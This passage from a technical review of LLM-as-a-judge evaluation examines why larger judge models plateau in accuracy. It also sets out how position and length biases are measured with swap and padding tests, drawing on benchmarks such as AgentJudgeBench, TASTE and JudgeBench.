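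People gained more, from 41% to 58%, but they also had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. When they gave half the judge models false beliefs as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges, had the largest drop. It picked the true claim 72% of the time before the debate and 48% afterwards, about the same as guessing.

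## Tasks on which larger judges do little better

A larger judge helps only if size or general ability supplies what the smaller judge lacked. If a verdict depends on information that is in neither the request nor the answer, a larger judge lacks it too. Sometimes the experts who set the labels disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge would often contradict them. Some tasks may also need an ability that models don't gain by getting better at maths and coding.

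In each case, accuracy stops rising as judges get larger, but the remedies differ. More context can supply missing information, and better labels can reduce disagreement, but neither gives a judge an ability it lacks. The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems is different because it should move as models learn to solve them.

### More parameters, same accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges of four sizes, the four MiniMax releases, and two strong judges from other makers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, on four datasets. Three of the datasets consist of pairs of answers. In the fourth, Judge's Verdict, the judge marks single answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

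| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge came first on all four. On the three paired datasets, the researchers compared each judge with the next size up, and each MiniMax release with the one before it. They took the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and tested whether chance could explain the split. Of the 18 comparisons, two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both were between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter judges, one on LLMBar and the other on Chatbot Arena.

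These tests compare only models of neighbouring sizes, so they can miss a gain that builds up over several steps. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 61.7% at 4 billion parameters to 67.8% at 32 billion, or about 26 more pairs judged correctly. That may be a real improvement, but it is small for eight times as many parameters.

The flat results on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict probably have different causes. Yang and colleagues compared the best judge's agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) with the agreement human annotators reached. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 and the humans 0.920, so a better judge could have scored much higher, but the larger Qwen3 models weren't better judges of those pairs. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge was already above the human figure, at 0.620 against 0.562, and the labels are too noisy to tell whether a still better judge is an improvement.

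### Grading plans for vague requests

Missing information is a bigger problem when judges grade agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentJudgeBench* contains 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 fields, such as IT support and contract management. Each task comes with 8 to 19 tools, a reference plan that uses two to five of them, and an easy, a medium and a hard version of the request. The plan stays the same across versions, but the harder ones are vaguer about what the user wants or which figures to use.

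Five models wrote plans for these requests, and six judges graded them. The judges were GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, QwQ 32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four things: the choice of tools, their arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covers. A program grades the same four things by comparing the plan with the reference. If $p_m$ is the program's mark and $\ell_m$ the judge's, then

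$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left|p_m - \ell_m\right|$$

In one task, a customer wants to know whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The reference plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount first, though the order of the two checks makes no difference, and QwQ 32B gave its plan full marks. The program gave the plan 0.33 for order, because only one of the three calls was in the expected position. QwQ's verdict was reasonable, but its alignment on this plan was therefore 83%.

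Without the reference plan, the judges' alignment was almost the same on hard requests. Averaged over the five graded models, it ranged from 77.9% for GPT-OSS 20B to 79.7% for GPT-5.4. The researchers describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% that "model capacity alone cannot overcome". Averaging the marks of all six judges didn't raise the ceiling. A judge still needs some ability to reach it, since Prometheus 2, an older model trained specifically as a judge, reached only 58% to 62%.

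The ceiling depends on which model wrote the plans that the judges grade. The last column below shows the alignment of a program that gives every plan full marks. By the formula, this alignment equals the graded model's average score.

| Graded model | Six judges, hard requests, no reference | Full marks for every plan |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
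| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |

On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the best judge did only as well as a program that doesn't read them. The prompt partly explains this, because it told judges without a reference to start from full marks. Any two judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time without the reference, compared with 79.1% with it. When the researchers changed the starting mark to 0.5, alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3's plans and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than a point for the other three models'. They conclude that the difficulty of the task limits alignment when the graded model is capable, and that the prompt matters mainly when it is weak.

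### Whether the judges or the scoring program set the ceiling

A vague request may allow several good plans, but the program accepts only one. To check whether the rewriting had changed the task, the researchers asked three models about 198 of the requests. For 77% of them, all three models agreed that the hard version still allowed the reference plan. The researchers didn't ask whether it also allowed other plans.

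GPT-5.4's scores as a graded model also raise doubts about the program. On easy requests, it scored 82.0%, below Llama 3.1 8B at 89.3% and SmolLM3 3B at 83.5%. SmolLM3's figure is inflated because it leaves out the 13% of its outputs on easy requests that the program couldn't read. Still, GPT-5.4 seems more likely to have often written sensible plans that differed from the reference than to be worse at planning than a model with 8 billion parameters.

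The paper's human check offers some support for the program's marks. An annotator looked at 120 plans for hard requests and accepted 445 of the program's 480 marks, or 92.7%. Agreement was lowest on arguments, at 82.5%, mostly because the program penalized extra arguments that the tool allows. On the choice of tools, the annotator sometimes accepted an equivalent tool or a reasonable extra call.

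Changing 35 marks out of 480 can move a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points. The judges fell 20 to 22 points short of full alignment on hard requests, so on this evidence faulty marks explain at most about a third of the shortfall. The rest would come from the judges and the prompt.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the program. Only one annotator checked each plan, with the reference plan and the program's marks in view, and it is easier to accept an existing mark than to arrive at a different one. The annotator accepted 97.5% of the marks for order, even though these marks penalise harmless swaps like the one in the purchase task. Either such swaps were rare in the sample or the annotator took the reference order as the standard.

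The researchers also compared the judges with the corrected marks, and all six were further from these than from the original marks, by 2.8 to 10.2 points. Four of those shifts are larger than 35 changed marks could produce, so the figures are hard to trust. They also come from judges that had the reference plan. Nobody has compared the verdicts judges give without a reference plan with those of people who also lacked one, which would settle the question.

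For now, the ceiling seems to come partly from judges that pass almost everything and partly from a program that is too strict about what counts as correct. Developers who see such a plateau have little reason to pay for a larger judge, but the plateau doesn't mean that the judge is wrong on a fifth of the plans.

### When a reference plan makes judges worse

If the judges lack information, showing them the reference plan should help. On hard requests, it raised the average alignment of the two best open judges, from 78.3% to 82.8% for QwQ 32B and from 78.1% to 82.7% for GPT-OSS 120B. But across all three difficulty levels, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Most of that loss came from the easier requests. On hard ones, GPT-5.4 gained about a point and Gemini lost less than one.

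Alignment fell mainly in the marks for order, where Gemini's dropped from 80.4% to 64.2%. The researchers think that these judges rely too heavily on the reference and stop checking the plan itself. In one example, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The plan left out the shelf life, and the program gave it 0.67 for order. With the reference, Gemini called the sequence logical and gave it 1. Without the reference, Gemini gave it 0.5 because of a repeated call. It missed the absent step both times, and the second mark counts as better aligned only because 0.5 is closer to 0.67.

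The researchers tested whether the content of the reference mattered by swapping in the plan from a different task. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans for hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right plan or the wrong one, and 84.6% with no reference. This suggests that the mere presence of a reference changed how Gemini graded. However, the paper's main results list 82.2% for Gemini with the right plan, which would mean that the wrong plan lowered its alignment by another three points.

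A judge can use a reference answer of one half to confirm that 0.5 is correct. But a reference plan shows only one of several ways to do the job, so the judge still has to decide which differences from it matter. Capable judges can reject a plan over a harmless difference or accept one despite a difference that matters, and the program that grades the judges doesn't always detect these errors.

### How much accuracy the labels allow

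Some questions have no reference answer, so the only standard is what experts prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert label on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. The weakest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

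Judging such proposals is hard for people too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

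Disagreement of this kind limits what any judge can score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. If two researchers agree with probability $A$, each of them is right with probability

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

A perfect judge would agree with one researcher's labels at the same rate, $a$, which is 62% for $A = 0.53$. On the unfiltered preferences, a perfect judge would therefore score barely higher than the 60% Fable 5 scored on the final test, and the scores of ever larger judges would level off at about 62%, whatever their ability.

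Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. Agreement with other researchers on the remaining pairs was 77%, and by the same formula a perfect judge would score about 87%. (A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.) A perfect judge would score well above 60% on the filtered labels, so disagreement among the experts can't explain why the models did so badly.

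### Research judgement and general ability

General ability didn't seem to help much either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on broad tests of agents when TASTE appeared in August 2026, but both scored near chance on it. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. Baig and colleagues also tried other models at several effort levels, but none improved at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time.

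The models fail partly because they misunderstand the task. The researchers and the models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models' explanations relied on this 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

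Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the other 74 pairs. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18. Before the limit on repeated proposals was applied, researchers agreed with one another on about 79% of pairs from different questions, so on most of the test Fable 5 was closer to the experts than the headline figures suggest.

Missing information could account for some of the remaining gap. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, commenters objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. But the researchers did better with the same text, so whatever the models lacked was something the researchers already knew or believed. That could be insight into which projects work,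 or it could be a shared taste, since all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

Baig and colleagues tried to supply some of this background by showing models examples of the researchers' preferences. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Models often used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor guide to whether a new proposal is good.

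*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* also found a plateau, on a different measure of research taste. Leading models were about as good as weaker open ones at ranking papers by how quickly they gathered citations. The researchers suspect the measure is at fault, and one reader asked whether a human researcher could score well on it. Without a human score, the flat result could mean either that the models are weak judges or that nobody could predict how quickly papers gather citations.

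Models have improved quickly at a related skill, choosing experiments for AI research tasks. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did this and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. An experiment soon produces a number that shows whether it was a good choice, while a safety proposal may take months to carry out and still leave experts divided. Developers can train models much more easily on quick, numerical feedback, which may be why progress in choosing experiments hasn't carried over to judging proposals. If so, a larger judge trained in the same way won't necessarily do better on TASTE, though 92 pairs are too few to rule out a modest gain.

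### Finding the cause of a plateau

*SoundnessBench* (2026) offers a way to tell whether poor results come from faulty labels or faulty judges. It has models rate the soundness of 1,099 research proposals, with labels based on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Experts relabelled 327 of the proposals after reading only the proposals themselves, so they had no more information than the models did. The study scores the same model verdicts against each set of labels, and then only on the proposals where both sets agree. Disagreement between the labels can't explain a judge's poor results on those proposals.

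A different prompt is also worth trying before concluding that a judge lacks the ability. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that the experts considered sound, but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 65%.

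## Position bias and judge size

Swapping two answers in a judge's prompt doesn't change which is better. As Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one of the two orders, whatever the right answer is. Evaluators can therefore measure position bias without ground-truth labels.

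### The swap test

The test takes two calls for each pair. In one call, the judge sees model X's answer in the first slot and model Y's in the second. In the other call, it sees the same question and answers with the slots exchanged. The evaluator then notes which model each verdict favours. If the judge has to choose a winner, there are four possible results:

| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Result |
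|---|---|---|
| first slot (X) | second slot (X) | X wins in both orders |
| second slot (Y) | first slot (Y) | Y wins in both orders |
| first slot (X) | first slot (Y) | flip towards the first slot |
| second slot (Y) | second slot (X) | flip towards the second slot |

The flip rate is the share of pairs that end in either kind of flip. A judge leans if one kind is more common than the other. If $f_1$ is the share of pairs that flip towards the first slot and $f_2$ the share that flip towards the second, then

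$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{share of verdicts for the second slot} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_2 - f_1}{2}$$

A judge can often change its choice when two answers are swapped, yet have little overall preference for either position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, had them compare answers on several criteria. On relevance, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 17.9% of pairs, and whichever came second on 2.9%. On naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%. Position therefore determined the choice about equally often on the two criteria (20.8% and 21.8% of pairs), but the net preference for the first position was 15.0 percentage points on relevance and only 4.6 on naturalness.

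A lean toward one slot distorts scores most when the order is fixed. MiniMax-M2.7 had a flip rate of 14.7% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Suppose a judge with this flip rate compares two equally good models, with X always first and Y second, and always picks the second slot when its verdict flips. The judge is consistent on 85.3% of pairs, and each model wins half of those, or 42.65%. Y also wins all the flipped pairs, so Y scores 57.35% and X 42.65%, a gap of 14.7 points between equal models. Even if X were better and won 55% of the consistent pairs, it would lose 46.9% to 53.1%.

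This is the worst case. If half of the flips went to the first slot and half to the second, the two equal models would each score 50%, though the verdict on one pair in seven would still depend on the order.

Flips can also come from randomness, because a judge whose choices vary between runs will sometimes pick a different answer even when the order stays the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a simple calculation to tell the two causes apart. If a judge picks X with probability $p$ in either order, it flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If it picks the first slot with probability $q$ regardless of the answers, it flips with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. A Gemma judge in the study flipped on 78.8% of comparisons. Randomness alone can't produce that rate, but a judge that picks the first slot 88% of the time can.

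A flip rate below 50% can't separate the two causes, so evaluators also need to repeat the prompt unchanged. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which covers 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They concluded that random variation did not explain the position bias of the capable judges.

### Flip rates and judge accuracy

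On LLMBar, the set of pairs designed to mislead a judge, Yang and colleagues found a flip rate of 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the four MiniMax releases. More accurate judges tended to flip less often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across all eight judges.

The correlation is very strong, but it comes from only two model families. Anything that sets MiniMax's models apart from small Qwen3 models, such as their training data, could produce most of the correlation. The MiniMax releases also don't form a series of sizes, and the newest of them, M2.7, had the highest flip rate of the four.

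A judge's flip rate also limits its accuracy. On a flipped pair, the judge is right in exactly one order, so a judge that flips on 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders. Yang and colleagues describe the result as an association on one dataset. To show that size reduces position bias, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in size, on several kinds of pairs.

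Norman and colleagues tested the link with accuracy more broadly, running the swap test on 17 of their 21 judges. In their JudgeBench results, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.89. The judges come from nine makers, so a difference between two families can't explain the correlation. The table shows nine of the 17 judges. "Lean" is how far the share of verdicts for one slot is from one half, and MT-Bench is Zheng and colleagues' question set.

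| Judge | Accuracy, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 15.6% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
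| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 12.7% | 0.047 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 36.7% | 18.9% | 0.192 |

Parameter count is a poorer guide to position bias than accuracy is. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs. The newer Qwen3 4B, with half as many parameters, did so on 44.4%. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, written by four models and similar in length. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, flipped its verdict on up to 53% of pairs, while GPT-OSS 120B flipped on at most about 25%. GPT-OSS reasoned before giving its verdicts, which may explain some of the difference.

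### Judges that repeat themselves and still lean

Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that at least one judge would be both highly repeatable and strongly biased. After about 541,000 judgments, they had found two, both widely used in commercial products: Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.988 out of 1 for repeatability. Both had a lean above 0.10. A judge that always picked the first slot would score a perfect 1 for repeatability, so developers who only check whether a judge repeats its verdicts will miss this bias.

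A higher tier doesn't guarantee a smaller lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.002 against 0.125), but GPT-5.4 leaned more than GPT-5.4-mini, even though it flipped less often. Norman and colleagues had also predicted that three models built to reason would each lean less than 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, all three ran with their reasoning switched off or limited.

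The exact sizes of these leans are doubtful, and the flip rates are safer to rely on. If a judge always chooses a winner, its lean can't be more than half its flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, the limit is about 0.095, or 59% of verdicts for one slot, but the reported lean implies 69%. Nine of the 17 judges exceed their limit. This may be because the researchers measured lean and flip rate in separate runs, or because MT-Bench allows ties. If they counted a tie as a verdict against the first slot, a judge that often declared ties would seem to lean even if it treated both slots alike.

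Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *BayesJudge*, which separates a judge's lean from the quality of the answers. Each pair has a quality difference $\theta$, and each judge has a position bias $\beta$, which is positive if it favours the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge prefers X to Y are

$$\ell_{\text{X first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{Y first}} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

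Adding the two equations removes $\beta$, and subtracting them removes $\theta$. Suppose a judge prefers X 80% of the time when X is first and 40% of the time when it is second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which makes $\theta$ about 0.25 and $\beta$ about 0.45. Without the bias, the judge would prefer X about 62% of the time. If X were only shown first, we couldn't tell whether the judge preferred it 80% of the time because of its quality or its position.

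Real judges give a verdict instead of a probability, so Zhang and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from many swapped pairs. On pairs of summaries from SummEval, a set of summaries that people have rated, all three of their commercial judges leaned towards the second slot:

| Judge | $\beta$ | Choice of second slot when the summaries are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
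| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |

The last column follows from the equations and leaves out ties. The raw verdicts show the same pattern. The researchers counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as biased on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot in both orders on only one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is 15 months newer than GPT-4o-mini and far more accurate on JudgeBench, yet it showed a much stronger lean when judging these summaries. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models in lean or flip rate. A judge's lean on one test therefore does little to predict its lean on another task.

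Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first slot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but it leaned towards the second on SummEval. Zarei and colleagues could reverse a judge's lean by moving the article being summarised. The table shows how often each judge chose the same slot in both orders, out of 1,200 pairs.

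| Judge | Article before summaries: first slot | Article before summaries: second slot | Article after summaries: first slot | Article after summaries: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two small OpenAI models, flipped about as often as GPT-4o-mini in both layouts, though GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning. Developers can't measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from every later score, because changing the prompt may reverse the bias.

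### Close pairs

Position has more influence when two answers are close in quality. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, a bias as large as GPT-4o-mini's makes a judge flip on about 63% of equally good pairs. If one answer is so much better that an unbiased judge would pick it 98% of the time, the biased judge still picks it 95% of the time in the slot the bias disfavors and 99% in the slot it favors, and flips on about 6% of pairs. These figures assume that position adds the same amount to the log-odds of every comparison, which may not be true of real judges.

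Shi and colleagues found evidence for this account in their 15 judges. The gap in quality between two models' answers strongly affected how consistent the verdicts were, while prompt length had little effect. However, part of the relationship between quality and consistency comes from how they measured quality. They estimated it from the judge's own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win for each model. A judge that flipped on every pair would give both models a win rate of 50%, so the gap would be zero. At a flip rate of 40%, each model's win rate must fall between 20% and 80%.

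Zarei and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on the judge: how similar the two summaries in each pair were in wording and sentence structure. Pairs that flipped were hardly more alike than the rest, with an average similarity in wording of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for consistent pairs. This is weak evidence against the account, because two summaries with similar wording can still differ by a serious error. Nearly all the summaries were also close paraphrases of one another, so the study had few clearly different pairs to compare. The researchers themselves think judges fall back on position when they can't see a difference in quality.

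Results from speech models are consistent with the account but don't isolate the effect of position. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that judges agreed with people when one speech model was clearly better, and much less when two were close. People also find close pairs harder, so position bias may not be the cause of the lower agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer at the top, choosing it 52.4% of the time, while the human graders had no significant preference for either position.

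How often a judge flips may depend on how large the difference between the two answers looks to it. The best support for this may come from Norman and colleagues' two sets of questions, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The difference between the right and wrong answers to a JudgeBench question is large to a judge that can solve it, but the two may look equally good to one that can't. Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The two most accurate judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, flipped less on JudgeBench.

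If that is right, a stronger judge should flip less on a fixed set of pairs because it can detect more of the differences. But developers often use strong judges to compare leading models, whose answers may be so similar that many pairs are close even for a strong judge. The flip rate might therefore not fall much as developers adopt better judges. The correlations with accuracy support the claim about fixed pairs. The claim about leading models is an inference, because none of these studies followed one judge as the models it compared became better and more alike. A direct test would keep the judge fixed and use human labels or an answer key to measure how close each pair is.

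### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy, which works whichever position the judge favors, is to judge every pair in both orders and average the two verdicts. A pair whose verdict flips with the order then gives each model half a point, as a tie would. In the earlier example, each model gets 42.65 points from the consistent pairs and 7.35 from the flipped ones, so both score 50%.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests swapping only a few pairs that are nearly tied, which needs few extra calls to detect position bias but doesn't correct the scores on the other pairs.

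Putting the answers in a random order requires no extra judging and removes the effect of position bias on average. Norman and colleagues did this for RewardBench because the usual way of loading that benchmark puts the better answer first in every pair, so without shuffling, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%.

If developers only want an average score, judging each pair once, in random order, can be the better use of their money. With 1,000 pairs, two equal models and a flip rate of 14.7%, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Judging the same pairs in both orders reduces it only to 1.5. Using the extra 1,000 calls on new questions, again in random order, reduces it to 1.1, though the models then have to answer twice as many questions. Developers still need to run both orders to find out how often the judge flips and on which pairs.

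Neither method decides which answer in a flipped pair is better. If one model is better on 60% of pairs, flipped and unflipped alike, averaging gives it a score of 58.5% when the judge's flip rate is 14.7%. At DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate of 53%, the score would be only 54.7%, which ranks the models correctly but shows less than half the true lead. Developers who need a winner for every pair, for example to choose training data, have to get it from another source, such as a person or a panel of other judges.

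Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't eliminate position bias either. When Zarei and colleagues added that option, flips from one winner to the other became less frequent in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But many judges named a winner in one order and a tie in the other, and total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its flip rate in the layout that puts the article first rose from 53% to 70%.

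The judges were more consistent when they also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on one criterion at a time. Even then, they chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. They called most of the rest ties in both orders, which made their uncertainty easier to see.

Dropping the flipped pairs leaves a less representative sample, with fewer hard comparisons. The remaining verdicts can also be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs that didn't flip. They were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped, close to the expected 50%, since only one of the two orders can give the right verdict.

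## Length and style bias and judge size

Length bias is harder to test for than position bias, because a longer answer may be better. It may contain a step or a caveat that the shorter one lacks, and a judge that picks it for that reason is judging correctly.

### Padding tests and correlations

In a padding test, researchers lengthen an answer without adding content and see whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to pad answers for CALM, a catalogue of 12 judge biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff applied CALM to newer judges in October 2026. Their paper, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reprints an example in which an answer that ended "the pen's a dollar, dude" gained the words "just one single dollar bill".

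The easier method takes existing answers and measures how often the judge prefers the longer ones. It can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that longer answers tend to have. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a perfect judge will choose the longer answer 60% of the time.

Lin's exam data show how misleading this can be. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, and the median rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the six judges. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, and their average scores were almost the same (87.5% and 86.8%). At high reasoning effort, Luna scored 5.5 points higher than Sonnet with answers less than half as long.

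Lin's explanation is that, among answers to the same question, the one that meets more of the marking criteria tends to be both longer and better. When two writers have different styles, length is a much weaker sign of completeness.

The comparison makes a large length premium unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's, a premium for length could have brought their scores level, and there are no human grades to check this against. The correlation may also be inflated by the blank answer sheet that served as a control, since Lin doesn't specify whether it was included. A blank sheet is always the shortest and gets zero. Even if all six model-written answers to a question got full marks, adding the blank one would produce a rank correlation of about 0.61.

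One way to test for length bias is to look only at pairs of answers rated equal in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken chat answers and found that every judge significantly favoured the longer answer. Its rankings of the models were still reliable, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular model.

### Why the results disagree

Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler text to answers in LLMBar's misleading pairs. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The more capable judges were clearly less affected, but as with position bias, the comparison is between two model families and doesn't isolate the effect of size. Qwen3 1.7B also did no better than guessing on the original pairs, and a judge that can barely tell which answer is better is more easily swayed by superficial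 differences.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. These figures can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 0.547, because that study added filler to answers, while this one used the difference in length between two answers and took its questions from MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single rubric and length measure.

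Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in MTalk-Bench, their test of spoken conversation. They subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one:

| Who judged | Longer answer chosen | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 |

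The paper concludes that models overvalue length more than people do, but only Qwen-Omni-Turbo's figure is much higher than the human one, and their margins of error overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts agreed best with people's, favoured length far less than people did. Quality also varied along with length. If the longer answers were often better, the human preference may have been reasonable, and Gemini may have missed something that people noticed.

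The length bias a study measures depends on the pairs it uses. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper by Thakur and colleagues, tested five judges on padded answers. Three preferred the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter version was instead a truncated answer, every judge chose the longer, complete version at least 88% of the time. Mixing the two kinds of pairs would make all five judges appear to prefer longer answers, even though Claude and GPT-4o did not prefer the padded ones.

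The type of material matters too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also take images as input and found that padding affected them more than swapping the answers did.

Differences between the prompts probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Lin's judges gave points for specific criteria, so extra words were unlikely to raise the score. CALM's prompt tells the judge to ignore length but also lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider. A judge that follows both instructions has to decide whether each extra sentence is detail or padding.

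### Newer judges mark padding down

In 2024, Ye and colleagues padded the worse of two answers and measured robustness, the share of a judge's verdicts that stayed the same. It ranged from 88.4% for Qwen2 72B to 97.7% for GPT-4o. They also noticed that some judges favored longer answers, while others penalized very wordy ones.

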